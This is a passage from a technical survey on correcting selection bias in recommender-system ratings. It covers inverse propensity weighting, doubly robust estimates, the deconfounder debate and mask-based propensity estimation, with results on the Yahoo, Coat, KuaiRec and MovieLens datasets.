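An analyst who trusted the naive estimate would have chosen the set of predictions that was four times worse. In this test, changing a one to a five adds four times as much error as changing a four to a five, but the naive average includes the ones only a sixty-fourth as often as the fours. It therefore makes the first set look about sixteen times better than the second.

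IPS and SNIPS were also close to the truth for the other three sets of predictions, and SNIPS usually varied less from one mask to the next. For predictions that lowered each rating by one star and turned ones into fives, the standard deviation was 0.031 with IPS and 0.012 with SNIPS. Schnabel and colleagues also estimated DCG, the unnormalized version of NDCG, for the top 50 recommendations. For the predictions that changed ones to fives, the true score was about 31 and the naive estimate was about 153. IPS and SNIPS both gave about 31, and neither consistently varied less than the other.

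They also varied the strength of the selection. Over most of the range, the IPS and SNIPS estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than the naive ones. When every entry was equally likely to be visible, SNIPS gave the same estimate as the naive method, and IPS was slightly worse because it still varied with the number of visible entries.

These comparisons used the true propensities. In a further test, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from smaller and smaller random samples of ratings, and the weighted estimates were never worse than the naive ones. But the true propensities depended only on the star value, as the estimation method assumed. The test therefore covers errors from small samples, but not errors from a wrong assumption about why people rate things. One of the ICML reviewers similarly asked whether the robustness might be an artifact of the particular propensities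 in the simulation.

### Fitting a table with weights

The same weights can go into the fitting of a low-rank model. The model in the 2016 paper predicts a rating from hidden user traits *v_u* and item traits *w_i*, plus an offset *a_u* for generous or harsh users, an offset *b_i* for items that most people like or dislike, and a constant *c*. The method, MF-IPS, chooses these to minimize

$$
\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{\big(x_{ui}-v_u^{\top}w_i-a_u-b_i-c\big)^2}{p_{ui}}+\lambda\big(\lVert V\rVert^2+\lVert W\rVert^2\big),
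$$

where *x_ui* is the observed rating and *V* and *W* collect the hidden traits. The last term discourages large trait values, which would let the model fit noise, and λ sets its strength. If all the propensities are equal, this is ordinary matrix factorization. Using SNIPS in place of IPS would not change which predictions minimize the weighted error, because its denominator does not depend on the predictions.

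A low-rank model cannot fit real ratings exactly, and the weights determine which errors it reduces first. For the hypothetical listener, an error on a 1-star song counts ten times as much as an equal error on a 5-star song. Ordinary factorization gives both errors the same weight, so it mostly fits the 5-star ratings.

Analysts also have to choose the number of traits and the value of λ. They usually try several settings and keep the one with the lowest error on held-back ratings, the kind of comparison that favoured the wrong model in Marlin's simulations. Schnabel and colleagues weighted the held-back errors as well. They split the volunteered ratings into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth. Because a rating had to be both volunteered and assigned to the training or test set, they multiplied its propensity by three quarters for training and by one quarter for testing.

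Unlike the joint models of Marlin and of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, this approach estimates the propensities first, by any method, and then fits any rating model that accepts weights. It doesn't need to sum over the possible values of each missing rating. But errors in the propensities carry over into the weights, and the rating model cannot correct them.

### Two ways to estimate the propensities

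The first method in the 2016 paper, naive Bayes, assumes that the chance of observing a rating depends only on the number of stars. Bayes' rule then gives the propensity of a rating of *r* stars as

$$
P(\text{observed}\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid \text{observed})\,P(\text{observed})}{P(r)}.
$$

The numerator is the share of the table that holds a recorded rating of *r* stars, which the analyst can count. The denominator is the share of the whole table that would have *r* stars if everyone rated everything. The analyst cannot get this from the volunteered ratings, so they need a small random sample.

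If two out of ten random songs are fives for the hypothetical listener, the estimated propensity is 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 for a five and 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 for a one, both of which are correct. If three happen to be fives, the estimates become 0.33 and 0.057, and the IPS estimate of her mean rises from 1.8 to 2.2, which is also the mean of the ten random ratings. The two means always match because the recorded counts cancel when the propensities are estimated this way. The volunteered ratings therefore add information about which listeners like which songs, but nothing to the estimate of the overall level.

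IPS uses propensities only for the observed entries, so the propensities can depend on the ratings even though the other ratings are unknown.

Naive Bayes makes the same assumption as CPT-v, the mask model that Marlin and Zemel tested. Marlin and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate CPT-v's five chances of observation, one for each star rating, from random ratings. With those estimates, a recorded 1-star rating would get about sixteen times the weight of a recorded 5-star rating.

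Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, object that real choices depend on more than the rating. A station may play one song far more often than another, whatever people think of them. Letting the propensity vary with both the song and the rating requires much more random data. The Yahoo table has 1,000 songs and five possible star ratings, so many of the 5,000 combinations would not appear in a random sample of a few thousand ratings. Huang and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates, and report better predictions on real data than when the propensity varies with only the song or only the rating.

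The second method in the 2016 paper is logistic regression. It predicts whether an entry is observed from recorded features of the user and the item:

$$
p_{ui}=\sigma\big(w^{\top}f_{ui}+\beta_i+\gamma_u\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},
$$

where *f_ui* lists the features, such as the user's age group or whether the shop promoted the item, and *w* holds their weights. The terms β*_i* and γ*_u* allow for popular items and active users. The method needs no random sample because the analyst knows for every entry, including the blanks, whether it is observed.

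In return, the method assumes that among entries with the same features and offsets, the chance of being observed does not depend on the rating. This makes the gaps MAR once the features are part of the record, which rules out the effect that most LaunchCast listeners reported, unless the features capture it. If a shopper looks at a coat because she likes its collar, and no feature describes collars, the method will not give her rating the right weight. *PUID* (2026), a paper on hidden causes in recommendation, notes that such unmeasured influences remove the theoretical guarantee for IPS.

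### The coat shop

Schnabel and colleagues collected the Coat data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 290 participants to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a simple web shop with 300 coats. Participants could filter the coats by type and browse them page by page. Each participant then used a five-point scale to rate 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 coats drawn at random.

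The 6,960 self-selected ratings, which fill 8% of the table, serve as training data. The 4,640 ratings of random coats serve as the test set. The data set also records each person's gender, age group, location and awareness of fashion, as well as each coat's type, colour and intended gender, and whether the shop promoted it on the front page. Schnabel and colleagues used these features to estimate the propensities by logistic regression.

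LaunchCast's radio listeners could ignore a song they had no strong feelings about, but every shopper had to supply 24 ratings. The selection in the shoppers' ratings therefore came mainly from which coats they chose to look at.

The lottery sometimes picked a coat that the person had already rated. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (Gupta, 2026) used the data to study how well language models predict a person's ratings, and removed these repeats first. This left 2,960 of the 3,200 random ratings for the 200 people in that evaluation, a loss of 7.5%, which is close to the 8% expected by chance. Anyone who keeps the repeats is testing partly on coats for which the model already has that person's rating, though this affects weighted and unweighted methods alike.

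### The results and the 5% sample

The main comparison used ratings of random items, with a separate model for each data set. It included the joint low-rank model of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, both with and without its model of the mask. Schnabel and colleagues gave the joint model a slight advantage by choosing its number of traits based on its test-set results.

| Method | Yahoo, squared error | Yahoo, absolute error | Coat, squared error | Coat, absolute error |
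|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-IPS | 0.989 | 0.810 | 1.093 | 0.860 |
| Unweighted factorization | 1.891 | 1.154 | 1.202 | 0.920 |
| Joint low-rank model | 2.175 | 1.177 | 1.214 | 0.884 |
| Same model, mask ignored | 2.166 | 1.179 | 1.220 | 0.892 |

Weighting reduced the squared error by 48% on Yahoo and by 9% on Coat, and all the differences between MF-IPS and the other methods were statistically significant. The much simpler CPT-v was competitive. Its best published results on Yahoo were a squared error of 1.115, which is worse than that of MF-IPS, and an absolute error of 0.770, which is slightly better.

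The Yahoo result depended on extra data. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random test ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities by naive Bayes, and reported errors on the other 95%. That split is fair, but unweighted factorization didn't use those 2,700 ratings, so the comparison combines the benefit of weighting with the benefit of knowing how often people give each rating to songs they didn't choose.

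Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, separated the two by running MF-IPS on Yahoo with several kinds of propensity. Only the last row uses random ratings.

| Basis of the propensities | Squared error on Yahoo's random songs |
|---|---|
| None (all equal) | 1.907 |
| How many songs the listener rated | 1.712 |
| How many listeners rated the song | 1.940 |
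| Both of these | 1.979 |
| Naive Bayes, assuming all five ratings are equally common | 1.954 |
| Naive Bayes with random ratings | 1.055 |

Without the random ratings, weighting helped a little in one case and made the predictions slightly worse in the other three. Nearly all of the gain on Yahoo therefore came from the random sample. On Coat, where the self-selected and random ratings differ less, the choice of propensities made little difference. A later section covers some less favourable results on Coat.

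Saito also scored the order of the predicted ratings with a version of NDCG that looks only at the top three songs. On Yahoo, the score was 0.351 both with equal weights and with weights based on random ratings. The weights based on random ratings nearly halved the squared error but did not measurably improve the ranking. This fits the suspicion raised by Marlin and Zemel's models that much of the improvement comes from lowering all the predictions together. A constant forecast based on the 2,700 random ratings would show how much of the gain comes from this, but neither Schnabel and colleagues nor Saito includes one.

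MF-IPS is still a standard baseline ten years later. *ConAlign* (2026), which proposes a newer correction for biased ratings, tests against it on both Coat and Yahoo R3. Finding good propensities also remains difficult, and *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a major challenge. In 2016, one of the ICML reviewers called the need for random ratings a significant limitation, since the real MovieLens and Netflix data sets contain none.

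## Short-video recommendations, doubly robust estimates and hidden causes

Yahoo's random ratings fill 1% of their table and Coat's fill about 5%. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users, has supplied two larger datasets for checking methods. The app records viewing time instead of a star rating, so every video shown has a value, even if the person gets bored and swipes past it. The app's software picks the videos, so the mask depends mainly on its predictions of what each person will like.

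In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a table of users and videos with almost no gaps. They picked users and videos that already overlapped heavily in the app's logs for July to September 2020, then changed the recommendation rule so that the app showed these users the remaining selected videos over 15 days. The few gaps left come from users who had blocked certain authors. A larger, sparser table covers more users and videos and leaves out every pair in the dense one. An analyst can train a model on the sparse table and check its predictions against the dense one, or hide part of the dense table by a known rule and test whether a repair recovers the hidden values.

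Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, used randomly chosen videos instead. For about two weeks in the spring of 2022, the app sometimes replaced one video in a recommended list with another drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583. Users didn't know about the swaps. Because the draws were uniform, the inserted videos serve as a random test set for the whole pool.

| Data | Users | Items | Entries | Share of table |
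|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, dense table | 1,411 | 3,327 | 4,676,570 | 99.6% |
| KuaiRec, sparse table | 7,176 | 10,728 | 12,530,806 | 16.3% |
| KuaiRand, random videos | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | about 0.6% |
| Yahoo, random songs | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 | 1% |
| Coat, random coats | 290 | 300 | 4,640 | 5.3% |

The dense table is complete but not a random sample of Kuaishou. The *KuaiRec* paper acknowledges that choosing users and videos for their overlap favours popular videos. Its tests found no significant difference between the table and the whole platform on six user features and six video features, but these were features such as age, location and type of background music, and did not include popularity.

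The same paper hid parts of the dense table and used the rest to test eight conversational recommenders, which can ask about a user's tastes before suggesting anything. When popular or well-liked videos were over-represented in the visible part, the ranking of the eight systems could change. Filling the gaps by matrix completion before the test only partly solved this problem.

### Combining weights with guesses

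IPS relies entirely on the propensities. Another approach trains a second model to guess the prediction error at every entry, including the blanks, and averages the guesses, so it relies entirely on them. The doubly robust estimate, which *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) applied to ratings, uses both the propensities and the guessed errors.

Let δ*_ui* be the true error of a prediction and δ̂*_ui* the guess, usually called the imputed error. The other symbols are the same as in the IPS formula. The estimate is

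$$
\hat{E}_{DR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat{\delta}_{ui}+\frac{R_{ui}\,(\delta_{ui}-\hat{\delta}_{ui})}{\hat{p}_{ui}}\right].
$$

Every entry contributes its imputed error. Where the rating is on record, the analyst can also see how far off the guess was, and adds that difference with an IPS weight so that it stands in for similar mistakes among the blanks. Averaging over the random mask replaces *R_ui* with *p_ui*, and subtracting the true error leaves the bias of a single entry:

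$$
\hat{\delta}_{ui}+\frac{p_{ui}}{\hat{p}_{ui}}(\delta_{ui}-\hat{\delta}_{ui})-\delta_{ui}
=\left(\frac{p_{ui}}{\hat{p}_{ui}}-1\right)(\delta_{ui}-\hat{\delta}_{ui}).
$$

The bias is the product of the errors in the propensity (the factor in the first bracket) and the guess, so it is zero if either is right.

Suppose an entry has a true error of 1, an imputed error of 0.6, a true propensity of 0.1 and an estimated propensity of 0.2. IPS contributes 1/0.2 = 5 when the entry is observed, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5, so its bias is −0.5. The doubly robust estimate contributes 0.6 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.6 when the entry is observed and 0.6 otherwise. Its average is 0.8, so its bias is −0.2. The standard deviation also falls, from 1.5 to 0.6.

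IPS is the special case in which every imputed error is zero, so the imputation model helps at an entry only if its imputed error is closer to the true error than zero is. If the imputed error in the same example were 3, the bias would be +1 and the standard deviation 3, both twice as large as for IPS. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) proposes a version designed to reduce the variance further.

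The 2019 method trains the rating model and the imputation model together, usually by holding one fixed while improving the other, then switching. The imputation model can learn only from observed entries, where the true errors are known, so its training also uses IPS weights. Bad propensities can therefore make the imputed errors wrong too, which means the method's two chances to be right are not fully independent. *PUID*, the 2026 paper on hidden causes, makes the same point about relying directly on estimated propensities.

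### A hidden cause of watching and liking

Both models usually work from recorded features, so they can miss an unrecorded cause that affects both what people see and how they respond. Statisticians call this a hidden confounder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, give the example of wealth on a shopping site. Richer customers see more expensive products because they have bought such things before, and they may also judge quality more harshly. If wealth isn't recorded, a model may underestimate the quality of expensive products.

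Consider a group of entries with identical features. Half have an error of 0 and a 0.3 chance of being observed, and half have an error of 1 and a 0.1 chance. The true average error is 0.5. The best propensity an analyst can estimate from the features is the average, 0.2, and IPS then gives

$$
\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.3\times 0}{0.2}+\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.2}=0.25.
$$

The naive average of the observed errors is also 0.25, because equal weights change nothing.

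The doubly robust estimate does no better. A quarter of the observed entries have an error of 1, so an imputation model that uses only the features will predict 0.25 for every entry. The weighted corrections then cancel, and the estimate stays at 0.25. Both models fit the data as well as the features allow, and both bias the estimate downward. More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident of 0.25. Either method would give 0.5 with the true propensities of 0.3 and 0.1, but estimating those requires knowing which half an entry belongs to.

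### Inferring the cause from what people watch

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, try to recover the hidden cause from the mask. A taste or circumstance that affects many viewing decisions should leave a pattern in a person's history. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a low-rank model to the table of ones and zeros recording who watched what.
2. Use it to calculate how strongly each person's traits point towards each film. This number is the substitute confounder.
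3. Fit the ratings with ordinary matrix factorization plus a term for the substitute, whose strength can differ from person to person.

Their example is a viewer who mostly watches westerns but has given high ratings to two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. Two ratings among many have little influence on ordinary factorization, but the deconfounded version gives them more weight because she was unlikely to come across those films.

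Wang and colleagues tested the method on random items from Yahoo and Coat. The table gives squared errors for one of their three rating models. "New" people are those whose ratings were not used to fit the item traits.

| Method | Yahoo, existing | Yahoo, new | Coat, existing | Coat, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factorization | 1.963 | 2.307 | 1.422 | 1.490 |
| IPS | 1.893 | 2.625 | 1.358 | 1.587 |
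| Deconfounded | 1.768 | 2.244 | 1.341 | 1.540 |

The deconfounded version beat the plain one in three of the four columns, by 3% to 10%. IPS made predictions for new people worse on both data sets, but its propensities here came from the fixed formula that Schnabel and colleagues had used to hide ratings in their MovieLens simulation, not from any random ratings. With propensities from a random sample, Schnabel's group had reached 0.989 on Yahoo, far below anything in the table. The two groups tuned their models differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

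The theory behind the method started a long argument. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), Wang and Blei reasoned that hidden causes of many decisions make those decisions correlated, so a trait that accounts for the correlations must capture the hidden causes. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) showed in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that this does not follow. In a film version of one of their counterexamples, each person flips one fair coin to decide whether to watch film A and another for film B, and the people who would enjoy a film are exactly those who watched one of the two but not both. The viewing decisions are uncorrelated, so the low-rank model gives nothing to adjust for, even though the two decisions together reveal exactly who would enjoy the film.

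The average for film A alone is still correct in this example, and a recommender needs only one film's average at a time. But Ogburn and colleagues object more generally that a model fitted only to viewing has no information about how its traits relate to the ratings, so it may explain the viewing perfectly and still miss the cause that matters for the ratings. They conclude that Theorem 7 of the original paper, on which the deconfounded recommender relies, is incorrect.

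Wang and Blei rejected the criticism in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), then restated their assumptions in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020). Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are enough for the substitute to control for confounding, but objected that the assumptions make a person's whole viewing history determine the hidden trait exactly. Some of the averages in the original theorems then refer to people whose combination of history and trait cannot occur, which is a failure of positivity. D'Amour, in *Comment* (2019), called the contribution important but remained sceptical of using the method to get a single estimate.

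Zhang and colleagues show how wide the uncertainty can be even when the analyst knows how common the hidden trait is. Suppose half of all users have the trait, but only 10% of those with a particular viewing history do. (The paper prints 20%, but its results follow from 10%.) Suppose also that 60% of the people with that history like a certain video. The analyst wants to know what share of all users would like the video.

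If nobody in the 10% likes it, then two thirds of the other 90% must like it, and the share among all users is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.67 = 0.33. If everyone in the 10% likes it, then five ninths of the others must, and the share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.56 = 0.78. The data fit any share from 0.33 to 0.78.

Their own remedy is to add a proxy, a recorded sign of the hidden cause, and they prove that a suitable proxy makes the answer unique. For instance, the prices of a customer's recent purchases give some indication of wealth. It is hard to find a suitable proxy, and to defend the claim that it reflects the right cause when nobody has recorded that cause.

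The deconfounded recommender's guarantee also requires that no hidden cause affects exposure to only one item. If someone watches a film because a friend appears in it, and likes it for the same reason, the rest of their viewing history contains no evidence of that cause.

### Allowing for a range of propensities

Sensitivity analysis accepts that the hidden cause is unknown and asks how much it could matter. Ding and colleagues' Robust Deconfounder, which *PUID* extends, works with the odds of being observed, the probability that an entry is observed divided by the probability that it is not. It assumes that the hidden cause multiplies or divides these odds by at most a number Γ, so Γ = 1 means no hidden cause. If *p* is the propensity estimated from the features, the correct IPS weight must lie between

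$$
1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\Gamma\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right).
$$

In the example with two halves, *p* is 0.2 and the analyst has a recorded error of 1 for 5% of all entries. Multiplying 0.05 by the smallest and largest weights gives a range for the average error.

| Γ | Smallest weight | Largest weight | Range for the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
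| 1.5 | 3.67 | 7 | 0.18 to 0.35 |
| 2.25 | 2.78 | 10 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 17 | 0.10 to 0.85 |

The range includes the true value, 0.5, only when Γ is at least 2.25. An analyst who picks 1.5 will get a range that excludes the true value, while picking 4 gives a range too wide to be very informative. The observed entries cannot show which Γ is right. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that limiting the hidden cause in this way is a strong assumption that still does not identify what users would have thought.

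The Robust Deconfounder trains a recommender by minimizing the error under the worst weights in the range. In the plain IPS version, this barely changes the entries' relative weights, which determine which errors training prioritizes. Errors are never negative, so the worst case always gives each observed entry the largest weight in its range. With Γ at 2.25, entries with propensities of 0.2 and 0.05 get weights of 10 and 43.75, a ratio of about 4.4. Ordinary IPS gives them 5 and 20, a ratio of 4. The effect can be larger in the doubly robust version, because its corrections may be positive or negative.

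*PUID* gives each user-item pair its own Γ, estimated from how much the recorded features reduce the uncertainty about whether the entry is observed. The argument for this has a gap, because according to the text a hidden cause should matter less when the recorded features already predict exposure well, but in the formula Γ rises as the features become more informative.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

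*PUID* compares these methods on three data sets, with each method built on the same matrix factorization with features. Its main measure, UAUC, is the chance that a model ranks an item the user liked above one they didn't, averaged over users. Random guessing scores 0.5. The last column is NDCG for the top 50 videos.

| Method | Coat, UAUC | Yahoo, UAUC | KuaiRec, UAUC | KuaiRec, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
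| Unweighted factorization | 0.661 | 0.587 | 0.678 | 0.662 |
| IPS | 0.663 | 0.593 | 0.745 | 0.668 |
| Doubly robust | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.747 | 0.674 |
| Doubly robust, one Γ for all | 0.683 | 0.609 | 0.764 | 0.641 |
| Doubly robust, personal Γ | 0.684 | 0.618 | 0.768 | 0.652 |

IPS gained only 0.002 on Coat and 0.006 on Yahoo. The doubly robust estimate gained about 0.02 on Coat and slightly more on Yahoo. *PUID* proposes a rival method, so its IPS scores also serve as a retest of IPS. They are consistent with Saito's finding that IPS does little for ranking.

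The large gains are on KuaiRec, where the researchers made the mask themselves by deleting entries from the dense table with probabilities that depended on the type of feedback. A propensity-based correction is much more likely to work when such a simple rule produced the gaps. However, both versions with a Γ have the highest UAUC but fall below unweighted factorization on NDCG, so they order the videos better overall but worse near the top, where recommendations come from.

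*PUID* also reports scores after randomly deleting a further 10% to 80% of the training entries, and describes this as increasing the hidden confounding. Random deletion makes the data scarcer but does not strengthen any link between watching and liking, so these results mostly measure how well the methods work with less data. The personal Γ did not always score higher. With 10% of Coat's training entries deleted, the doubly robust method scored 0.686 with one Γ for everyone and 0.685 with a personal Γ.

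The number of variants keeps growing. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) compares its method with six based on IPS and thirteen based on doubly robust estimates. For fairness, all of them estimate propensities by logistic regression, and none may use random ratings, which produced nearly all of the gain on Yahoo in Saito's tests.

### What a random sample adds

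A random sample can correct for the hidden cause without identifying it. Suppose an analyst measures randomly chosen entries from the group with two halves and finds that half have an error of 1 and half have an error of 0. The biased record contains an error of 1 for 5% of the group and an error of 0 for 15%. Dividing these by the shares in the random sample gives 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, the correct propensities. Schnabel and colleagues used this naive Bayes calculation. It works here because it lets the propensity depend on the outcome, which already reflects the hidden cause's effect.

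A hundred random entries would put the average error at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which easily rules out 0.25. Correcting the predictions for each person takes far more random entries. KuaiRand has about 43 random videos per user and 156 random showings per video, while Yahoo has ten songs per listener and 54 ratings per song. Samples of this size can correct the overall level and perhaps the level for each item, but they can't separate the hidden causes that affect one person from those that affect another.

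Several methods therefore use the random data to guide a model trained mostly on biased data. *PUID* describes one that adjusts the propensity weights until the resulting model does well on the random sample. Another, KDRec, trains a "teacher" model on the random sample and uses its predictions to help train a second model. The objection to KDRec is that a teacher trained on so little data is unreliable.

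Random recommendations also have a downside for the company, since most people would rather see videos chosen for them. Kuaishou therefore made few of them, and the KuaiRand data contain about 270 ordinary recommendations for every random one. The ordinary recommendations cover 32 million videos but the random ones cover only 7,583, so the random sample gives direct evidence about only a tiny fraction of the catalogue.

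### Testing the tests

Testing on random entries works well for measuring average error but can be misleading for judging a list of top recommendations. Finding the best of ten random songs is much easier than finding the best of a thousand, and a model that does well at one may not do well at the other. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) found that the usual scores on random test sets differ from scores on fully observed data, so researchers have misjudged debiasing methods. It proposes a corrected estimate of recall, the share of the items a user likes that reach the top of the list.

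Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used KuaiRec to check the more common practice of testing on entries held back from the biased record. They ranked 123 versions of standard recommendation models twice, once by their scores on entries held back from the sparse table and once by their scores on the dense table. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

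For KuaiRec, τ was negative under every design tested, from −0.17 to −0.59. The model that did best on the dense table came 35th in the ordinary test that agreed most closely with that table. Changing how many videos the models chose from, or how long someone had to watch a video for it to count as liked, never made τ positive.

Agreement was better for films, where the reference was 51 MovieLens users who had said how much they wanted to see each of a large set of films. In the comparison Parajuli and colleagues consider most useful in practice, τ reached 0.29, which is positive but weak. They suggest several reasons for the difference, including that they treated viewing time as a rating, but they did not test these reasons separately. Their study compares ways of testing models and includes no debiasing methods.

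One of the simplest models came third on KuaiRec's dense table. It uses only an average for each video and an adjustment for each user, so it ranks the videos in the same order for everybody. Its NDCG for the top ten was 0.654, against 0.672 for the best model. As with the constant forecast on Yahoo's random songs, an almost unpersonalized prediction was hard to beat when the test data didn't share the training data's bias.

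## MovieLens and estimating propensities from the pattern of gaps

In the coat shop and the video app, analysts estimated propensities from recorded features or from a random sample. MovieLens 100K, the film ratings used in Schnabel and colleagues' simulation, includes no random sample, and neither do most ratings datasets. Although 94% of the ratings are missing, the mask is complete, because the analyst knows whether each person rated each film.

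Structure in the mask can be enough to estimate the propensities. Suppose a radio station has 200 rock fans and 200 jazz fans, and plays 50 rock songs and 50 jazz songs. Everyone rates each song in their favourite style with probability 0.5 and each other song with probability 0.05. Two rock fans will have rated about 13 songs in common, while a rock fan and a jazz fan will share only two or three. The analyst can therefore group the listeners by which songs they rated, without using the rating values, and can group the songs in the same way. About 5,000 of the 10,000 pairings of a rock fan with a rock song have a rating, as do about 500 of the 10,000 pairings of a rock fan with a jazz song, and those shares estimate the propensities.

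The hypothetical listener with a hundred songs had the same propensities, 0.5 and 0.05, but we could not estimate them from her record alone because nothing linked one song to another. Here, the other listeners' records link the songs.

Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, turned this idea into a general method. When they rearranged the rows and columns of the masks for Coat and MovieLens, blocks appeared in both. One group of MovieLens users supplied most of the ratings of documentaries, and one Coat group consisted of men with little interest in fashion. Ma and Chen found these groups from the gaps alone and used the recorded features only to interpret them.

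### Fitting a low nuclear norm table to the mask

Real masks rarely fall into perfect blocks, so Ma and Chen make a looser assumption based on the nuclear norm. Any table can be written as a sum of simple patterns, in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The singular value decomposition is the standard way to split a table into such patterns, and each singular value is the size of one pattern. The rank is the number of patterns, and the nuclear norm is the sum of their sizes.

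A 1,000 × 1,000 table of ones contains a single pattern and has a nuclear norm of 1,000. If the same table is filled with +1s and −1s by coin flips, the entries are just as large, but the nuclear norm is about 27,000 because reproducing the table takes a thousand patterns. So when the nuclear norm is low for the size of the entries, a few patterns account for most of the table, even if its exact rank is high.

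Ma and Chen write each propensity as a logistic function of a number *A_ui*, so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and assume that the table *A* has a low nuclear norm. For *m* users and *n* items, the method has three steps:

1. Choose the table *A* that makes the actual mask *R* most probable, within limits on its nuclear norm and on its largest entry:

$$
\max_A\sum_{u,i}\Big[R_{ui}\log\sigma(A_{ui})+(1-R_{ui})\log\big(1-\sigma(A_{ui})\big)\Big],\qquad \lVert A\rVert_*\le\tau\sqrt{mn},\quad |A_{ui}|\le\gamma.
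$$

2. Convert each entry into an estimated propensity, *p̂_ui* = σ(*A_ui*).
3. Fit the ratings with any method that accepts weights, giving each observed rating a weight of 1/*p̂_ui*.

Without the limits, the best fit would give every observed entry a propensity of 1 and every blank a propensity of 0. All the observed ratings would then have equal weights, and the correction would do nothing. With the limits, the fit has to reproduce the mask using patterns that many users and items share.

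Davenport and colleagues designed the fitting algorithm in a 2014 paper to complete tables of yes-or-no answers. The mask has no missing entries, so Ma and Chen use the algorithm to smooth it instead.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Ma and Chen prove that, with high probability, the average squared error of the estimated propensities is at most

$$
4e\tau\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),
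$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The theorem requires the true *A* to satisfy the limits in the first step, which keeps every propensity away from 0 and 1, though a modified version of the method allows propensities of exactly 1. It also requires each entry to appear independently of the others.

If the ratings and predictions are bounded too, the weighted error on the observed ratings approaches the true error over the whole table as the table grows. The main term in that second bound is proportional to

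$$
\frac{\sqrt{\tau}}{p_{\min}\,\hat p_{\min}}\cdot\left(m^{-1/4}+n^{-1/4}\right),
$$

where *p_min* is a floor under the true propensities and *p̂_min* is a floor under the estimated ones. If both floors are 0.01, the denominator is 0.0001. Halving the term takes sixteen times as many users and sixteen times as many items.

The bounds are too loose to be useful for a data set like MovieLens. Suppose the smallest propensity is 0.01 and *A* has rank one, so τ = log 99, or about 4.6, is enough. For 943 users and 1,682 films, the bound on the squared error of the propensities is about 2.8, although the squared error between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 100 million users and as many films. The theorem shows that the method works in the limit, so evidence for using it on real tables has to come from experiments.

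Ma and Chen acknowledge that assuming independence is unrealistic, since observing one entry can make another more or less likely to appear. For example, someone who rates the first film of a trilogy will probably rate the second. They also note that the theory fails when a propensity is exactly zero, which the next section discusses. In 2026 Agarwal and colleagues still described the assumptions of positivity and independence as the two major limitations of the literature.

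### Results on MovieLens and Coat

Ma and Chen added the weights to six existing methods. The table gives the squared error of each method without weights and with weights from the mask. For Coat, it also gives the errors with the two kinds of propensity that Schnabel and colleagues used. Unlike those two, the mask method needs neither random ratings nor recorded features.

| Method | Coat, no weights | Coat, naive Bayes | Coat, logistic | Coat, mask | MovieLens, no weights | MovieLens, mask |
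|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic factorization | 1.000 | 1.034 | 1.025 | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.845 |
| Factorization with offsets (SVD) | 1.203 | 1.246 | 1.234 | 1.202 | 0.862 | 0.821 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.488 | 1.418 | 1.248 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| softImpute | 1.064 | 1.052 | 1.069 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.933 |
| Max-norm | 1.168 | 1.460 | 1.537 | 1.471 | 0.911 | 0.977 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.329 | 1.340 | 1.396 | 0.939 | 0.934 |

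On MovieLens, the mask weights reduced the error of probabilistic factorization by about 6%, from 0.896 to 0.845. The lowest error of any method, 0.821, was also achieved with these weights. But the test entries were a random tenth of the ratings users chose to give, so they share the bias of the training data, and a lower error on them is not evidence that the method removed that bias.

A weighted version of the test error falls from 0.902 to 0.853. It is meant to estimate the error over the whole table, but its weights come from the same model of the mask, so if that model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

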